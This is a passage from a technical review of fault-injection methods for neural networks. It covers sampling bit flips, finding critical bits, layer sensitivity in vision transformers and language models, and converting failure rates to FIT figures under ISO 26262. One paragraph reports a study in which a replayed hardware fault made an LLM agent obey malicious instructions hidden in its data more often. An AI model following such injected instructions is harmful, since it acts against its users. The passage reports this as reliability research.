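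The ideal qᵢ would be proportional to πᵢ × Aᵢ, and a single test would then give the exact answer. But nobody can calculate those probabilities without already knowing the answer, so Tyagi and colleagues approximate them by assuming that a flip reduces accuracy by 15% in the top exponent bit, by 8% in the next four and not at all elsewhere. Poor guesses mean the estimate needs more tests to converge, but they don't bias it. Because the target is accuracy, this rule draws the dangerous bits slightly less often than the others, whereas estimating the failure rate calls for drawing them more often.

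Tyagi and colleagues count the tests until the estimate stays within 0.3% of the true value, and do not give a confidence interval. They know the true value because they tested every fault in two small networks and treated 500,000 sampled faults as the full population in the larger ones. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a user who doesn't know the true value cannot tell when to stop testing.

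A confidence bound can remain valid under importance sampling if no fault has too small a chance of selection. Suppose that half the draws in ResNet-20 come from all bits at random and half from bit 30 alone. Each failure in bit 30 is then weighted by 0.06 and each failure elsewhere by 2. If 74% of bit-30 flips cause failures and no other flips do, this design needs about one twenty-sixth as many tests as a uniform sample for the same margin. With 1,000 tests, the 95% margin would be 0.18 percentage points. However, only about 484 of those tests would hit other bits, and even if none of them caused a failure, those bits could still add as much as 0.6 points to the failure rate. Because no result counts for more than 2, the intervals for bounded values can account for these possible failures, whereas a standard error calculated from the observed results would not.

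Other work uses unequal sampling to find harmful faults quickly, without estimating how common they are. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses gradients to estimate how strongly each weight, activation and bit affects the output, then draws faults accordingly. On average, 59.4% of the selected faults were harmful, up to 15 times the share among uniformly drawn faults, and the method reached this level in fewer than 100 tests. Because *ISimDL* does not reweight the results, the 59.4% measures how well the method picks targets and is not an estimate of the network's failure rate.

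Reweighting would not always help. One of the simpler schemes from Colucci and colleagues makes each bit twice as likely to be drawn as the bit below it. The lowest of 32 bits then has about one chance in four billion of being drawn, and a failure there would need a weight of about 134 million. The estimate is unbiased in theory, but any realistic campaign would miss the low bits. Colucci and colleagues also let users mix in a share of uniformly drawn faults, which would keep the weights manageable.

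Relevance scores can serve a similar purpose when the aim is to choose which weights to protect. In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025), bit flips in the weights with the highest relevance scores damaged the classifier AlexNet more than bit flips in its largest weights. The comparison ranks weights but gives no failure rate for the whole network.

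### Searching for the critical bits

To protect every dangerous bit, an engineer needs a list of them, which a random sample cannot provide. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) searches for these bits on the assumption that a larger change to a value has a larger effect on the output. It searches the 0 bits and the 1 bits of each value separately, because flipping a 0 moves the value in the opposite direction from flipping a 1. In each group, it first flips the middle bit. If the output fails, it treats all higher bits in the group as dangerous too and continues the search among the lower ones. If the output does not fail, it treats all lower bits as harmless and continues among the higher ones. A 32-bit value takes about six tests instead of 32.

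The search found an average of 99.56% of the critical bits in four driving-related networks, using about 20% as many tests as an exhaustive campaign, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical. Random injection with the same number of tests found about 19%. Even with as many tests as the exhaustive campaign, random injection found only 63% because it could draw the same bit more than once, whereas sampling without replacement would have found them all.

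The assumption fails when a corrupted value reaches the output by several routes whose effects partly cancel. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an error of x changes the output by 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0). An error of 2 changes nothing, while an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. A search that starts with the larger error would wrongly classify the smaller one as harmless. In a version of AlexNet with a normalization step that breaks the assumption, nearly a quarter of the flagged bits were harmless.

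These tests injected faults into computed values stored as 32-bit fixed-point numbers, where flipping a higher bit always changes the value more. Stored weights may behave differently. Kastner Lab's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS’26* (2026) reports many exceptions to the rule that a more significant bit of a weight is more sensitive than a less significant one. The lab's PrioriFI tool tries to flip the most sensitive weight bits first without relying on that rule. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool that also ranks weights bit by bit.

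A search or ranking has no confidence bound because its mistakes are systematic. BinFI would miss the same bits if it were run again on the same network and images. Its estimates of the overall failure rate were within about 0.2 points of the exhaustive results, but checking this required the exhaustive results. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend random injection as more efficient when only the overall rate is needed.

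### Testing fewer images

Experimenters usually test each fault on the whole test set, so they can also save time by using fewer images. *DEAR-CNN* (Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues, 2025) injects the standard sample of about 16,640 faults but tests them only on the images that are hardest for the intact network to classify. These images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small disturbance can change the prediction. A small set of them revealed nearly all the faults that change at least one prediction. Finding every such fault with images in random order took almost the whole test set.

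The confidence bound for the sampled faults still holds, but it applies to a particular definition of failure. In MobileNetV2, 9.7% of the faults changed at least one of 10,000 predictions, while only 2.49% of all fault-image pairs gave a changed prediction. The hard images that Bellarmino and colleagues keep are suited to estimating the 9.7% rate, although any reduced set can miss faults but not add any, so it gives a lower limit. They would overstate the 2.49% rate, because predictions on the easier images change less often.

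### Predicting failures without injecting every fault

Prediction can replace much of the fault injection. Bires and colleagues mention machine-learning models that rank vulnerable components and semi-analytical methods that calculate how errors spread. Some analytical models assume that the total disturbance reaching a neuron is normally distributed because many errors add up there. This assumption is more plausible when many bits in a memory flip at once than for a single flip of bit 30, which produces one very large error that dominates the sum.

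A prediction has no sampling error, but it can be wrong by any amount. Agreement on a few small networks does not bound its error on a new network, but testing a random sample of faults in that network can. If a predictive model classifies every possible fault as harmful or harmless, its predicted failure rate differs from the true rate by no more than the share of faults it misclassifies. An experimenter can inject 3,000 faults drawn at random from the full list and compare the results with the predictions. If they all agree, then at 95% confidence the model misclassifies at most 0.1% of faults, and the true failure rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the predicted one. With six disagreements, the limit is about 0.4 points.

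For a true rate of 2.3%, the same 3,000 tests without a model would give a margin of about 0.54 percentage points. The bound holds even if the model is inaccurate, provided the experimenter fixes the model's predictions before drawing the sample and does not train it on the sampled faults.

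## Which layers and components are most sensitive

A failure rate for the whole network doesn't show which parts cause the failures. To decide what to protect, an engineer needs each part's failure rate and its share of all failures, which depends on how many bits the part holds. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri and colleagues measured failure rates by layer, component and bit position in one vision transformer and repeated some of the work on a larger one.

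### The two networks

| | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | EuroSAT satellite photos, 10 classes | CIFAR-100 photos, 100 classes |
| Accuracy without faults | 97.9% | 90.99% |
| Thresholds for collapse and severe loss | 20% and 50% accuracy | 10% and 40% accuracy |
| Injections across the whole network | 16,538 | 16,575 |
| Failure rate (99% interval) | 2.93% (2.60 to 3.27) | 3.18% (2.83 to 3.53) |
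| Catastrophic share of failures | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| Failure rate of bit 30 | 87.35% | 87.73% |

A failure is catastrophic if the network produces non-finite values or its accuracy falls below the lower threshold. The paper does not state the tolerance for smaller drops.

The two failure rates differ by 0.25 points, or 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap. Much of the agreement, which Bhaduri and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern holds across architectures, comes from averaging over 32 bits. In any FP32 network, a failure rate of 87% for bit 30 contributes 2.7 points to the total.

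The paper attributes 95.6% of failures in ViT-Small to bit 30. That share is too high if all bits are equally likely to flip, because bit 30 was tested 888 times and each of the seven lower exponent bits only 351 times. The published figures imply 779 failures in bit 30 and about 36 in the other seven combined. Weighting every bit position equally reduces bit 30's share to about 90%. The paper also describes the failure rate as rising steadily from bit 23 to bit 29, but bit 26 has the highest rate of the seven, at 3.13%, and bits 27 to 29 range from 1.71% to 2.28%.

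The top exponent bit is clearly the most sensitive. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, found this for the weights of ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny in both FP32 and FP16. To protect that bit, they copied it over the two lowest mantissa bits of every weight and took a majority vote of the three before inference. At high error rates, this preserved more accuracy than a standard error-correcting code and used no extra memory.

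### The 10,700-fold saving

Bhaduri and colleagues report a saving of up to 10,700 times, which is the number of bits in ViT-Tiny divided by the number of network-wide injections:

176,843,072 / 16,538 ≈ 10,693.

The exhaustive campaign would give the exact failure rate of every layer and bit position, while the sample gives one rate for the whole network. Including the layer, component and bit campaigns brings the total to about 26,000 injections, and the ratio of exhaustive to sampled injections falls to 6,800. The ratio depends mainly on the size of the network. For ViT-Small, it is about 41,900 with the same formula and almost the same number of tests.

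The team's own contribution is to plan the layer campaigns using the network's measured failure rate instead of p = 0.5. They credit this with cutting the sample from about 16,500 tests per layer to 280. However, they also relaxed the margin of error from one percentage point to two and the confidence level from 99% to 95%, which alone reduces the sample to about 2,400. Using the measured rate reduces it by a further factor of 8.6.

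### Ranking the layers

The layer campaigns covered 15 parts of ViT-Tiny, including its 12 transformer blocks. The final normalization layer, just before the classification head, had the highest failure rate, at 11.1% (18 failures in 162 tests). The published 95% interval of 7.4% to 14.8% uses the layer's 384 parameters as the population size instead of its 12,288 bits. The corrected interval is wider, at 6.3% to 15.9%, but the layer still stands out from the other parts.

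A rate of 11.1% corresponds to about 3.6 dangerous bits per parameter, so bit 30 alone can't explain this layer.

The blocks are much harder to rank. Block 4 had 12 failures in 280 tests and block 0 had five, a difference of 1.7 standard errors before correcting for the number of blocks compared. If all 12 blocks had a true failure rate of 3%, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about nine failures, which is more than the published gap of seven.

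Bhaduri and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in rank, but they consider the higher rates of blocks 2 to 5 more stable and suggest that errors are less easily diluted in the middle of the network. Fewer than 2% of random orderings would put the four highest-ranked blocks next to each other, which supports the pattern. But the team identified the pattern after seeing the results, and block 6, next to the group, ties with block 0 for the lowest rate.

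The component campaign examined the final normalization layer and the six components of each of blocks 2 to 5:

| Component | Failures in tests | Rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final normalization | 10 in 116 | 8.62 |
| Block 2, normalization before attention | 8 in 116 | 6.90 |
| Block 2, second MLP layer | 11 in 164 | 6.71 |
| Block 4, attention output projection | 9 in 164 | 5.49 |
| Block 3, second MLP layer | 8 in 164 | 4.88 |
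| Block 2, query, key and value projections | 6 in 164 | 3.66 |
| Block 2, first MLP layer | 3 in 164 | 1.83 |
| Block 3, attention output projection | 2 in 164 | 1.22 |

Within a block, attention mixes information between tokens, the vectors that each represent one image patch. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately, through two weight matrices with an activation function between them.

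Bhaduri and colleagues conclude that the second MLP layer is consistently more fragile than the first. In block 2, which they chose as an example, the second layer had 11 failures and the first had three, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. They report differences in the same direction in blocks 3 and 5, which makes the conclusion more credible than block 2 alone would. The exact rates are less reliable, because even if all 16 matrix components had a true failure rate of 3%, about one such campaign in six would produce a component with 11 or more failures.

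### An average over tensors

The paper describes drawing a tensor first and then a weight within it, which oversamples small tensors. The published parameter count matches a standard ViT-Tiny layout with 152 tensors. Each block has 12 of them: four large weight matrices, four bias vectors and four normalization vectors. If the procedure works as described, two-thirds of the draws within a block land on the eight vectors, which hold only 2,496 of the block's 444,864 parameters, or 0.56%.

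Across the whole network, normalization parameters would receive about a third of the draws while making up 0.17% of the parameters. The failure rate for a random bit flip could therefore lie outside the published interval. For example, if flips in normalization parameters caused failures 4% of the time, flips elsewhere would have to cause failures an average of 2.4% of the time to give the published total. Nearly all bits are elsewhere, so the true rate would also be about 2.4%, below the published lower limit of 2.60%.

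The team could correct this without new injections if the logs record which tensor each fault hit. Each result from a tensor with m elements then needs a weight of

152 × m / 5,526,346.

A failure in one of the largest matrices then has a weight of 4.06, and a failure in a 192-element vector has a weight of 0.005. If failure rates are similar across tensors, the 16,538 tests are only as precise as about 4,700 uniformly sampled ones, and the margin of error at 99% confidence grows from 0.34 to about 0.6 percentage points.

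The block ranking would have the same problem if the layer campaigns drew faults in this way. About 187 of each block's 280 tests would have hit the vectors, so the ranking would mostly reflect faults in biases and normalization parameters. The final normalization layer would not be affected because its two tensors are the same size. If the program drew larger tensors more often than the paper describes, the published estimates need no correction.

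### How an error travels through a transformer

A normalization layer rescales the numbers in each token. For the i-th number, xᵢ, it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ × (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's numbers, and γᵢ and βᵢ are the stored scale and shift. A flip in γᵢ affects position i in every token of every image until something reloads the parameter.

Normalization also changes errors that arrive from earlier layers. Suppose one of the 192 numbers in a ViT-Tiny token becomes an enormous value M, while the others stay ordinary. The mean is then about M/192 and the standard deviation about M × √191/192. After dividing, the corrupted number becomes √191, or 13.8, and every other number becomes about −0.07. The size of M has cancelled out, but so has the information in the other 191 numbers. (If M exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, its square overflows in FP32,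 and the result may be zeros or non-finite values, depending on the software.)

Later layers can't easily repair this. Each block normalizes and processes a copy of the token, then adds the result to the original. This addition, called a residual connection, leaves M in the original token, so M reaches every later normalization layer. The classifier may then give nearly the same answer for every image, which would fit the high share of collapses.

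Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, observed this effect in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They flipped bits in the results of matrix multiplications and found that the attention output projection and the last matrix of the MLP were especially sensitive. In both models, normalization follows these components, so one large error there shifted the mean and standard deviation and altered the whole token. In ViT-Tiny, the same two kinds of component write directly to the residual path, and both appear near the top of its component table.

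An error in the first MLP layer has to pass through the activation function before it reaches the residual path. In a vision transformer this is usually GELU, which turns a large negative number into almost zero but lets a large positive one through. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions between 0 and 1, limits errors more. An enormous score can at most make one token take all of another's attention, and the result is still computed from ordinary values. This protects the query and key projections, which determine the scores. It doesn't protect the value projection, although Bhaduri and colleagues say it does, because the network multiplies by the values after the softmax, so an enormous value passes through unless its attention weight is zero.

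The final normalization layer has no later layer to absorb an error. It scales every token, but the standard classifier reads only one, so the layer's position probably matters more than the number of tokens it scales. Even a moderate increase in one scale can let a single number dominate the class scores. If a scale is 2 or more, flipping any of several bits would also enlarge it. Either effect could give a parameter more than one dangerous bit, but the study did not break down the layer's failures by bit.

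Convolutional networks can also reduce errors through clipping and pooling. Clipping each activation to the range seen in normal operation limits very large values, though the result may still be wrong. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small region of its input, so it discards large negative errors but passes on large positive ones. Average pooling shrinks moderate errors, but an error of 10³⁷ averaged over 64 values is still about 10³⁵.

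### A high failure rate can mean few failures

Using the published ViT-Tiny rates and assuming that every bit is equally likely to flip, the shares of all failures are:

| Part | Share of all bits (%) | Failure rate (%) | Share of all failures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final normalization layer | 0.007 | 11.11 | 0.03 |
| Block 4 | 8.0 | 4.29 | 12 |
| Block 0 | 8.0 | 1.79 | 5 |
| Bit 30 in every parameter | 3.1 | 87.35 | 93 |

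Faults in the most fragile layer cause about one in every 3,800 of the network's failures. Protecting that layer would take little memory, since it has only 384 parameters, but would barely change the network's failure rate.

*SANAI* (2026), a study of protection against bit-flip attacks, found that in every network it examined, a few early or narrow layers with few weights were fragile, while the large late layers that held most of the weights were robust. The test flipped bits in one layer at a time at a fixed rate, so the small layers received fewer flips, but those flips still reduced the network's accuracy more.

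For faults in arithmetic, a layer's exposure depends on how much it computes rather than how many bits it stores. *ALBERTA* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimates a layer's vulnerability by multiplying its share of the network's multiply-and-add operations by the chance that an error in its output changes the predicted class. In DeiT-Base and DeiT-Tiny, errors in the prediction head were the most likely to change the class, and the head accounted for close to half of all changed predictions in the experiment.

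Few random hardware faults would hit DeiT-Base's head, though, because it performs only about 0.005% of the model's operations. It processes one token, while each block processes nearly 200. Even if every error in the head changed the prediction, those errors would cause only about 0.5% of failures, given the overall failure rate of 0.98% that Liu and colleagues report.

That 0.98% is doubtful because the layer sizes used to calculate it look wrong. Liu and colleagues put the patch embedding, which converts image patches into tokens, at about 100 times the size of a layer inside a block, but in DeiT-Base it performs about a quarter as many operations as either MLP layer. They appear to have counted all the patches for the embedding but only one token for the layers inside the blocks. The measured chances of a changed prediction don't depend on this count, so the ranking of layers by failure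 rate is unaffected.

### Other evidence from image networks

Studies disagree on whether early layers are the most sensitive part of a convolutional network. Bires and colleagues found that the first three layers of ResNet8 had the highest activation failure rates. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work that also found lower convolutional layers more sensitive to changes in their weights. But Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found early layers resilient.

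Early layers can be more or less sensitive than later ones, because an early error passes through more layers that may absorb it but can also spread to more of the network. Sensitivity also depends on whether the fault corrupts a weight or an activation. A convolutional layer applies the same weight across the whole image, so a corrupted weight in an early layer with a 32-by-32 output affects 1,024 output positions at once, whereas a corrupted activation initially affects only one position.

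In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four vision transformers with ResNet18 and ResNet50, all in INT8. They injected errors into additions and multiplications at a fixed rate, then measured how much accuracy improved when they fully protected one layer or module. This improvement varied more between layers in the ResNets than in the transformers, perhaps because attention mixes information from the whole image and transformer blocks all do similar amounts of computation.

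In the transformers, protecting the MLPs helped most, and protecting attention helped much less. Xue and colleagues attribute this to softmax and to the large number of operations in the MLPs. A module with more operations receives more errors, so their measure reflects each module's share of the total damage. It doesn't show that a single error in an MLP is more harmful than one in attention.

Block rankings also differ among vision transformers. Liu and colleagues found that DeiT-Base was most resilient from the third block to the middle of the eighth, roughly where Bhaduri and colleagues found ViT-Tiny most fragile. The two experiments are hardly comparable, however, because Liu and colleagues corrupted activations but kept the results within their normal range, assuming that a clipping mechanism would catch anything larger. This excludes the very large values that cause most failures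 in ViT-Tiny.

*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) studies random bit flips in INT8 weights, whose limited range bounds the error each flip can cause. In two 12-layer models, the early and middle layers were the most sensitive. Two 24-layer models were much less sensitive overall, and their first layer was the most sensitive. Removing each layer in turn, with its input passed on unchanged, reduced accuracy in a similar pattern. When errors are bounded, a layer's sensitivity therefore seems to depend largely on how much that layer contributes to the network's accuracy.

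### Layers of language models

*Not All Errors Are Equal* introduces LLMFI, a fault injector that can target a chosen layer, component and moment while a language model runs. The main experiments tested the models Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma on 13 tasks, with ten injections per question.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* found that the last three or four blocks were the most sensitive to faults in values computed while generating the first output token. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Phi scored 85.20% without a fault, 81.26% to 82.21% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.16% to 80.39% with a fault in one of the last three. Errors in earlier blocks probably do less damage because more layers remain to dilute them. The difference between earlier and later blocks is only one or two points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

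Differences between components in the last block were larger. Faults in the MLP's last matrix, which compresses the data back to the token's usual length, reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 76.78%. The MLP's first matrix, which expands the data, was the most resilient component. *Not All Errors Are Equal* attributes this to the change in length, because expanding spreads an error over more numbers and compressing concentrates it. This doesn't fit the experiment well, because LLMFI flips the bit after the multiplication, when the data has already been compressed. The residual-path explanation fits better, since the corrupted number goes straight into that path.

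A protection test supports the component ranking. Checksums on matrices whose output is the same length as their input or shorter, including the two that write to the residual path, prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering only about 31% of the matrix computation.

Xie and colleagues instead found earlier layers more vulnerable. They corrupted all the components of a block at a chosen error rate while the model read the prompt, so many errors entered at once and carried into later blocks. LLMFI's layer test used one bit flip while the model processed a single token. An isolated error is more likely to fade than many errors spread over the whole prompt.

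*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* ranks components by how often corrupting their output changes the generated text. In all six models, the output head, which converts the last token into scores for the next word, was the most vulnerable, with a rate above 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. Normalization was the least vulnerable, generally below 2%. This low rate is compatible with the ViT-Tiny result because the GPU experiment corrupts one instruction once, while a flip in a stored scale affects every later use of it.

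The same study's layer rankings are less reliable. It reports vulnerability peaks in scattered layers, such as the first layer of Llama3.2-3B and several layers of GPT2-large. But silent corruptions were rare. If the published total covers all six models, there were 200 in 18,000 runs. At that rate, the 5,000 runs for the layer comparison in GPT2-large would produce about 56 corruptions, or between one and two per layer. The results also conflict, since GPT2-large appears less vulnerable than GPT2 in the component comparison but more vulnerable in the layer comparison.

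Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so a bit flip may land in weights that aren't in use. On ARC, a weight fault while the model read the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.38 points in the ordinary Phi model and 0.66 points in its mixture-of-experts version. Faults in computed values lowered the two models' accuracy by similar amounts. The router, which chooses the experts, is highly sensitive but holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults seldom hit it.

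### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model processes the prompt and fills its key–value cache in a stage called prefill, then generates the answer. LLMFI treats the first output token as a separate stage. The table shows average accuracy for the three models on BoolQ, where the answer is one word, and HumanEval, where the model writes a program.

| Task and fault | No fault (%) | Prefill (%) | First token (%) | Later tokens (%) |
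| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ, computed value | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.71 | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
| HumanEval, computed value | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.43 | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

On BoolQ, faults after the first token can't change the answer, because the model has already given it. A fault in a computed value does the most damage at the first token, where it hits the calculation that produces the answer. A fault during prefill may only affect the processing of a part of the prompt that hardly influences the answer. On HumanEval, weight faults are more harmful than faults in computed values at every stage, because the model keeps using the corrupted weight as it writes the rest of the program.

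Xie and colleagues also found prefill more sensitive than generation when they injected errors into one stage of LLaMA-2-7B at a time. They attribute this to the model reusing the corrupted cache for every new token. But they used the same error rate in both stages, so a long prompt would also receive more errors than a short answer. LLMFI avoids this problem by injecting one flip per run. Neither comparison measures each stage's share of real failures, because a model that spends most of its time generating text also incurs most of its faults during generation.

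Faults reduce accuracy more at some output tokens than at others. When 100 faults were injected at each of several positions in the answer to one GSM8K arithmetic problem, accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to ten percentage points at two. *Not All Errors Are Equal* suggests that the reasoning depends on the tokens at those two positions, such as a number used in a later calculation.

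The measured effect of faults in the key–value cache also varies by layer. Phi scored 82.50% on ARC with faults in layer 8's cache but only 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. These scores are consistent with 99 and 88 correct answers in 120 trials per layer. If that was the sample size, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which would not be surprising by chance for two layers picked from 32.

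An error can propagate further when the model controls software. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one random weight and kept the fault in place for an entire task. In AgentDojo, which tests tool use over several steps, agents based on Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24.4% of the faulty runs that contained a malformed tool call. The agents could see that an action had failed and try again. They never recovered when the model repeated one token until it reached its output limit, which happened in 11.3% of faulty runs.

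Other faults left the agent's output fluent but wrong, such as an otherwise valid action with an incorrect number. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had made the agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data and replayed it across the whole test. Such attacks then succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as before. They chose this fault because it had already caused a security failure, so it doesn't represent random flips. Over all random faults in the same model, the attack success rate was practically unchanged, at 32.5% compared with 32.7%.

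## From a sampled failure rate to failures in the field

The failure rate p describes what happens after a bit has flipped. To predict how often a product will fail, an engineer also needs to know how often bits flip. The usual unit is FIT (failures in time), the expected number of events in a billion hours of operation. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, give the conversion for one hardware structure, such as a cache:

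failures (FIT) = number of bits × raw upset rate per bit (FIT) × p

The figure for a whole chip is the sum over its structures.

ViT-Tiny's weights occupy 176.8 million bits, and 2.93% of the sampled flips caused failures. Schirmeier and colleagues averaged three large field studies of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, and got 0.057 FIT per megabit. At that rate,

176.8 × 0.057 ≈ 10 FIT of upsets

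10 × 0.0293 ≈ 0.30 FIT of failures.

One device would have an upset in its weights about every 11,000 years and a failure about every 390,000 years. A fleet of a million devices running continuously would have a failure about every 20 weeks.

Larger models have more upsets. A language model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so at the same rate each copy has an upset about every 16 years. An operator running 10,000 copies would see one about every 14 hours if nothing corrected memory errors. Even so, two independent upsets would rarely hit the same copy before someone reloaded it, which supports injecting one fault at a time.

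FIT measures how often failures begin, not how long they last. A corrupted weight can spoil every output until the system reloads the weight, so failures in two products with the same FIT can cause very different amounts of damage.

### Raw upset rates

The three DRAM studies found 0.044, 0.061 and 0.066 FIT per megabit, in memory generations (DDR2 and DDR3) that newer ones have since replaced. Other memories have very different rates. Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment*, put a small DRAM chip for embedded devices in a neutron beam and measured 0.39 FIT per megabit for single-bit upsets. SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, can be far more sensitive. Bodmann, Oliveira and Rech, in *Accurate FIT Rate Estimation Through High-Level Software Fault Injection*, measured the caches of two ARM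 processors in a beam. They report a cross-section, which is the effective target area that one bit presents to neutrons. For the processor made in a 28-nanometre process, it was 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm². About 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour reach the ground in New York, so a megabit has

1.99 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 13 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 26 FIT.

The other processor, made in a 65-nanometre process, comes out at 237 FIT. The table applies each rate to ViT-Tiny, as if that kind of memory held all the weights without error correction:

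| Memory | Raw rate (FIT per megabit) | Upsets (FIT) | Failures (FIT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM in service, lowest study | 0.044 | 7.8 | 0.23 |
| DRAM in service, average | 0.057 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Embedded DRAM, beam test | 0.39 | 66 | 1.9 |
| SRAM, 28 nm, beam test | 26 | 4,600 | 130 |
| SRAM, 65 nm, beam test | 237 | 42,000 | 1,200 |

The 99% sampling interval for ViT-Tiny runs from 2.60% to 3.27%, a factor of about 1.3. The three field studies of ordinary DRAM alone differ by a factor of 1.5, and the values in the whole table differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

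Soft error rates have risen between some recent chip generations and fallen between others. *Soft Error Characterization of D-FFs at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology* (Xiong, Feeley and colleagues) found that flip-flops made in a 5-nanometre process had about twice the overall soft error rate of 7-nanometre ones. The increase was 148% for alpha particles and 168% for thermal (slow) neutrons, but only 26% for fast neutrons. *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER from 16-nm to 3-nm* (Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) found that the SRAM error rate per bit rose from the 7- to the 5-nanometre generation, then fell from 5 to 3. At 3 nanometres, the rate also depended exponentially on the supply voltage, so the same chip can have very different rates in its normal and power-saving modes.

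Manufacturers publish measurements for their own products. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists rates for programmable chips by generation and memory type, as reference data and not as a specification. AMD's estimator adjusts the measured rates for the operating environment and adds the contribution of alpha particles. An AI accelerator has no single raw rate because it combines external DRAM, on-chip SRAM and flip-flops, each with its own sensitivity and protection. The SRAM can account for most upsets even when it is small. At 26 FIT per megabit, the 512-kilobyte cache of the 28-nanometre ARM processor has an upset rate of about 110 FIT, 11 times the rate for all of ViT-Tiny's weights in average DRAM.

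More injections can't reduce this uncertainty. For the embedded DRAM, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.43 FIT per megabit, or roughly 12% either side of the estimate. ViT-Tiny's failure rate is uncertain by about 9% at the same confidence. If the two errors are independent, the product of the two estimates is uncertain by about 14%. Quadrupling the injections would halve the 9% but reduce the 14% only to 12%. These figures are for a chip that has been tested in a beam, and the raw rate for an untested chip could be wrong by a large factor.

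### The targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety functions from A to D. Random hardware failures should violate the safety goal at a rate below 10 FIT for grade D, the strictest, and below 100 FIT for grades B and C. The limit covers all the hardware behind the function, including sensors and control electronics, so failures in the memory holding a network's weights can account for only part of it.

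At 0.30 FIT, ViT-Tiny in average DRAM would use 3% of the grade D allowance. In unprotected 28-nanometre SRAM, the same network with the same sampled failure rate would reach 130 FIT and exceed both limits.

In *Whose fault is it?*, Efody works backwards from the target. Dividing the permitted FIT by the raw FIT gives the largest acceptable failure rate, which determines how many injections are needed. If the designer allots 1 FIT to the weights, p must stay below 10% in average DRAM, and about 30 injections without a failure would show that at 95% confidence. In the 28-nanometre SRAM, p must stay below 0.022%, which requires about 14,000 injections without a failure, a test that ViT-Tiny would fail almost immediately.

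The standard also sets a target for a percentage, the single-point fault metric:

1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (total fault rate)

The score should be at least 90% for grade B, 97% for C and 99% for D. If the weight memory were the only hardware, and every failure violated the safety goal, ViT-Tiny would score 1 − 0.0293, or 97.1%. The raw rate cancels out, so sampling error matters. The 99% interval, from 96.7% to 97.4%, includes the grade C target. Efody advises enlarging the sample in such cases, and points out that a design with a comfortable margin needs far less analysis than one that barely meets its target. Grade D would require a mechanism that catches about two-thirds of the failures.

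Efody adds that the standard recommends analysing transient faults on a gate-level description of the circuit. A failure rate estimated by flipping bits of the weights in software can therefore be one term in the calculation, but it can't replace the analysis of the chip.

### When a lower percentage means more failures

Schirmeier and colleagues use a small program to show how failure percentages can mislead. The program stores the letters "Hi" and prints them. It runs for eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, which makes 128 possible faults. Of these, 48 spoil the output, or 37.5%. They then "harden" the program by adding four instructions at the start that do nothing. The program now runs for 12 cycles and has 192 possible faults. The same 48 are harmful, so the failure rate drops to 25% even though the program is no safer.

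A real protection scheme had the same effect. Hardening the test program SYNC2 with checksums and duplicated data cut its failure rate from 12.93% to 1.24%. But the hardened program took 32 times as long to run and used nearly twice as much memory, so the number of harmful faults rose from 85.5 million to 502 million, making a run almost six times as likely to fail. In another program, BIN_SEM2, the same scheme reduced the number of harmful faults about 1,600-fold.

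The remedy is to compare the estimated number of harmful faults, which is the size of the fault population times the sampled failure rate. This number measures the risk per completed run. But the hardened SYNC2 fails about 80% less often per hour, because each run lasts much longer. The count per run is the right measure for a system with a fixed amount of work, and the hourly rate is right for one that runs continuously regardless of how much it completes.

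For stored weights, the number of bits plays the part of run time. Suppose a network has 100 million bits and a failure rate of 3%, so 3 million of its bits are harmful when flipped. To add redundancy, the designer trains three such networks and averages their outputs, with a limit on extreme values. A flip in one network now has to overcome the other two, and the failure rate halves to 1.5%. But the system has 300 million bits, of which 4.5 million are harmful:

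| | Bits (millions) | Failure rate (%) | Upsets at 0.057 FIT per megabit | Failures (FIT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
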